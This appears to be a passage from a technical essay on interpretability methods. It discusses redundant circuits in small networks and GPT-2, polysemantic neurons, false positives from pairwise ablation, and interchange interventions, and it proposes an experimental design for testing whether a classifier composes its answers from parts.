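A group of neurons that produces the right answers on its own may not show how the network does the task, because other groups may produce them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network small enough to search almost exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed the exclusive-or of two inputs. They listed every possible circuit, meaning a subset of neurons and connections, and checked whether each still gave the right answers when everything else was deleted. Eighty-five circuits made no mistakes, and the neurons in each could be read as logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways.

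As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, so classifiers with many classes may have fewer interpretations. But the researchers still found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

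Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same thing in GPT-2, on the task with John and Mary. They searched for a sparse set of connections that does the task with all others set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. Two of the resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and were both 100 percent accurate, but shared only 96. The circuits from 20 searches used 7,382 different connections in total, and only 11 of these appeared in every circuit.

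A circuit reduced to three connections, which form a path from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, reached 86.7 percent accuracy on its own. Removing any one of these connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31 percent. The interaction for each pair is about +68 points.

This result looks like extreme backup, but a threshold could also explain it because the measure is accuracy. Guessing between two names would give 50 percent, so the double removals must push the model toward the wrong name rather than just delete information. The attention head is also one of the negative name movers, which lower the logits of names they attend to. With everything else set to zero, it probably attends to all words equally and suppresses "John" more than "Mary" only because "John" appears twice. If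 so, the three connections solve the task by a different method from the intact model's main one.

Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that each search finds one of many equivalent circuits. As a check, they trained small models that used different components for two rules, and their tests detected the difference.

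The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The 11 connections common to all 20 circuits in GPT-2 were over 90 percent accurate on their own, even though the search had penalized overlap between circuits. Still, neither result supports calling a selected group "the" wheel neurons, because another group might work equally well and interact differently with the window neurons.

### Neurons that stand for several things

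Groups of neurons are also poor substitutes for concepts when single neurons respond to several things. Let *w* be 1 if an image shows wheels and 0 otherwise, and define *v* the same way for windows. Suppose one layer has the neurons *n*₁ = ReLU(*w* + *v*) and *n*₂ = ReLU(*w* − *v*). The first responds to either part, and the second responds to wheels without windows. A car neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(*n*₁ − 1), a strict conjunction of wheels and windows.

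On a picture of a car, *n*₁ is 2 and *n*₂ is 0. Removing *n*₁ turns the car neuron off, removing *n*₂ does nothing, and removing both has the same effect as removing *n*₁, so the interaction between the neurons is zero. But erasing the wheels, the windows, or both from the picture would turn the car neuron off, so the interaction between the *parts* is −1. Ablating these neurons would therefore not reveal that the car neuron responds to the conjunction of wheels and windows.

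The usual response is to intervene on directions (weighted combinations of neurons) instead of individual neurons. In this example, the right combination could change the signal for wheels without changing the signal for windows. But there are infinitely many directions, so a search is more likely to find one that gives the expected result for the wrong reason.

### Selecting groups and pairs

Ranking neurons by their single effects can miss dormant backups. Testing every pair avoids this problem but can produce false positives. A layer of 512 channels has 130,816 pairs. If none of them interacts and the measurements contain only random noise, the largest measured interaction will still be about 4.4 standard errors above zero. With a standard error of 0.1 logits, that is an apparent interaction of about +0.44, which looks convincing unless the experimenter reports how many pairs were tested.

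The remedy is to measure the selected pairs again on separate images, as Bau and colleagues did with single neurons when ranking them. A real interaction should reappear, while one produced by noise will average zero.

### Swapping one part for another

Ablation tests whether removing part of a network makes it go wrong, which can happen in many ways. A stronger test is to predict the particular new answer that an intervention will produce. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed such a test as part of causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm accurately describes a network at a high level. Each variable in the algorithm corresponds to a group of neurons or a set of directions. If the description is accurate, changing a variable in the algorithm should lead to the same answer as making the corresponding change in the network.

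The experiment, called an interchange intervention, combines patching with a prediction from the algorithm:

1. Patch the neurons that correspond to one variable from a source input into a run on a target input.
2. Run the algorithm on the target input, with the same variable set to its value on the source input.
3. Check whether the two answers match. The share of matches over many pairs of inputs is the interchange intervention accuracy.

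In the earlier example of a classifier with five animals and five objects in 20 combinations, the target image might be a cat with a hat and the source image a dog with a ball. If the experimenter copies only the animal neurons' activations from the source to the target, the predicted answer is "dog with hat". That answer is wrong for both images, and random damage would seldom produce it.

A network that adds points for matching parts passes this test. After the swap, "dog with hat" matches on both parts, while "cat with hat" and "dog with ball" each match on only one. A network with a conjunction neuron for each class also passes, because both inputs to its "dog with hat" neuron are now active.

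Now suppose the layer has no separate animal neurons, only one neuron for each of the 20 pairs. The neuron for "dog with hat" is inactive on both images, so no swap can activate it. The result depends on which pair neurons the experimenter took for animal neurons:

| Pair neurons in the swapped group | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| "Cat with hat" and "dog with ball" | Dog with ball |
| Only "dog with ball" | A tie between the two original answers |
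| Only "cat with hat" | A guess among all 20 classes |
| Neither | Cat with hat |

The test should include pairs that were not used to choose the neurons, because a flexible search might find directions that give the right answers only on the swaps it used. The experimenter could select the animal neurons using swaps that should produce 12 of the 20 pairs, then test them on swaps that should produce the other eight. Two further controls are useful. Copying the animal neurons from a cat with a ball should change nothing, and copying the object neurons from the dog with a ball should give "cat with ball".

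Even a perfect score shows that the parts are separable at that layer and that later layers use them, but not that a general rule combines them. A network could detect animals and objects separately, then look up each of the 20 pairs in a memorized table. A swap in the earlier layer would select another entry in the table, so the network would pass. Testing for a general rule would require combinations the network never saw in training, and a 20-class network has no label for those. An experimenter would need a model that names the animal and the object separately.

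A perfect score doesn't show that a network uses one particular algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms on their exclusive-or network and found perfect matches for both, in 159 different places. They note that the score doesn't test everything causal abstraction requires, which includes an account of the neurons the description leaves out.

Searching for directions adds the risk of finding ones that work through hidden pathways. Distributed alignment search, a common method, trains a transformation of the activations until the swaps produce the predicted answers. When Liu and Chen ran it on models with planted pathways, 81 to 100 percent of its successes on one task came mainly through pathways whose neurons left their normal range. Penalizing unnatural activity in later layers reduced that share to under 5 percent in GPT-2. In an unmodified 7-billion-parameter Qwen model,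 Liu and Chen kept the search away from the directions that normally carry the information. The search still succeeded in some cases, and about 30 percent of these successes on a grammar task depended on neurons in later layers leaving their normal range.

Grant and colleagues instead trained the search to produce states close to natural ones. On a small artificial task, this reduced the distance from the natural states by more than three quarters without losing accuracy, though they warn that it doesn't rule out hidden pathways. Some researchers defend such searches because a description that predicts and controls a network's answers is useful even if it isn't the only one. That is a good reason to use the method to steer a network, but a weaker reason to use it to test whether the network composes its answers from parts.

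### An adequate design

Suppose the claim is that the classifier needs its animal neurons (A) and object neurons (B) together. An experiment that could support or refute it would go as follows:

1. Choose A and B in the same layer, without overlap, using one set of images and only some of the pairs. Do everything else on new images, including some of the unused pairs.
2. Take a cat with a hat as the target and a dog with a ball as the source. Run the target untouched, with A replaced by its activations on the source, with B replaced, and with both replaced.
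3. Reverse the direction. Start from the dog with a ball and insert A, B and both from the cat with a hat.
4. Record all the logits, the margin of "cat with hat" over a fixed rival, and whether the answer is correct.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with 100 pairs of random groups from the same layer, matched to A and B in size.

The rival should share no part with either image, for example "bird with shoe". If the network adds *s* points for each matching part, the margins in step 2 are 2*s*, *s*, *s* and 0, and the interaction is zero. If it computes a strict conjunction, they are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the interaction is −1. If either part is enough, they are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the interaction is +1. If the rival were "dog with ball", the conjunction's effects would look additive, because the last run would activate the rival's own neuron and the margins would be 1, 0, 0 and −1.

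Comparing steps 2 and 3 also tests whether A and B contain everything the later layers use to identify the two parts. If they do, both steps pass through the same four states, and the interactions have the same size and opposite signs. If the interactions don't match in this way, other neurons must carry some of the information. For instance, the answer might remain "cat with hat" after the experimenter replaces both groups, because backup neurons outside A and B still respond to the cat.

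Matched replacements keep whatever the two images have in common, so ablating with them can miss shared signals that the network may also need. Vaidyanathan and colleagues saw this in GPT-2. When the replacement prompt only exchanged the two names, it still contained a repeated name, and the induction heads that help detect the repetition no longer ranked among the 26 most important heads. A second set of replacements, from images without any animal or object, would show whether such shared signals matter. But an effect that appears only with the second set is not evidence about a particular animal or object, as with the constant neurons in the questions about capital cities.

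Each pair of images requires two runs without intervention, plus six interventions for each of the 101 pairs of groups, or 608 runs in total. For 1,000 pairs of images, that is about 600,000 runs, far fewer than the 45 million batches that the Shapley values for Inception-v3 required.
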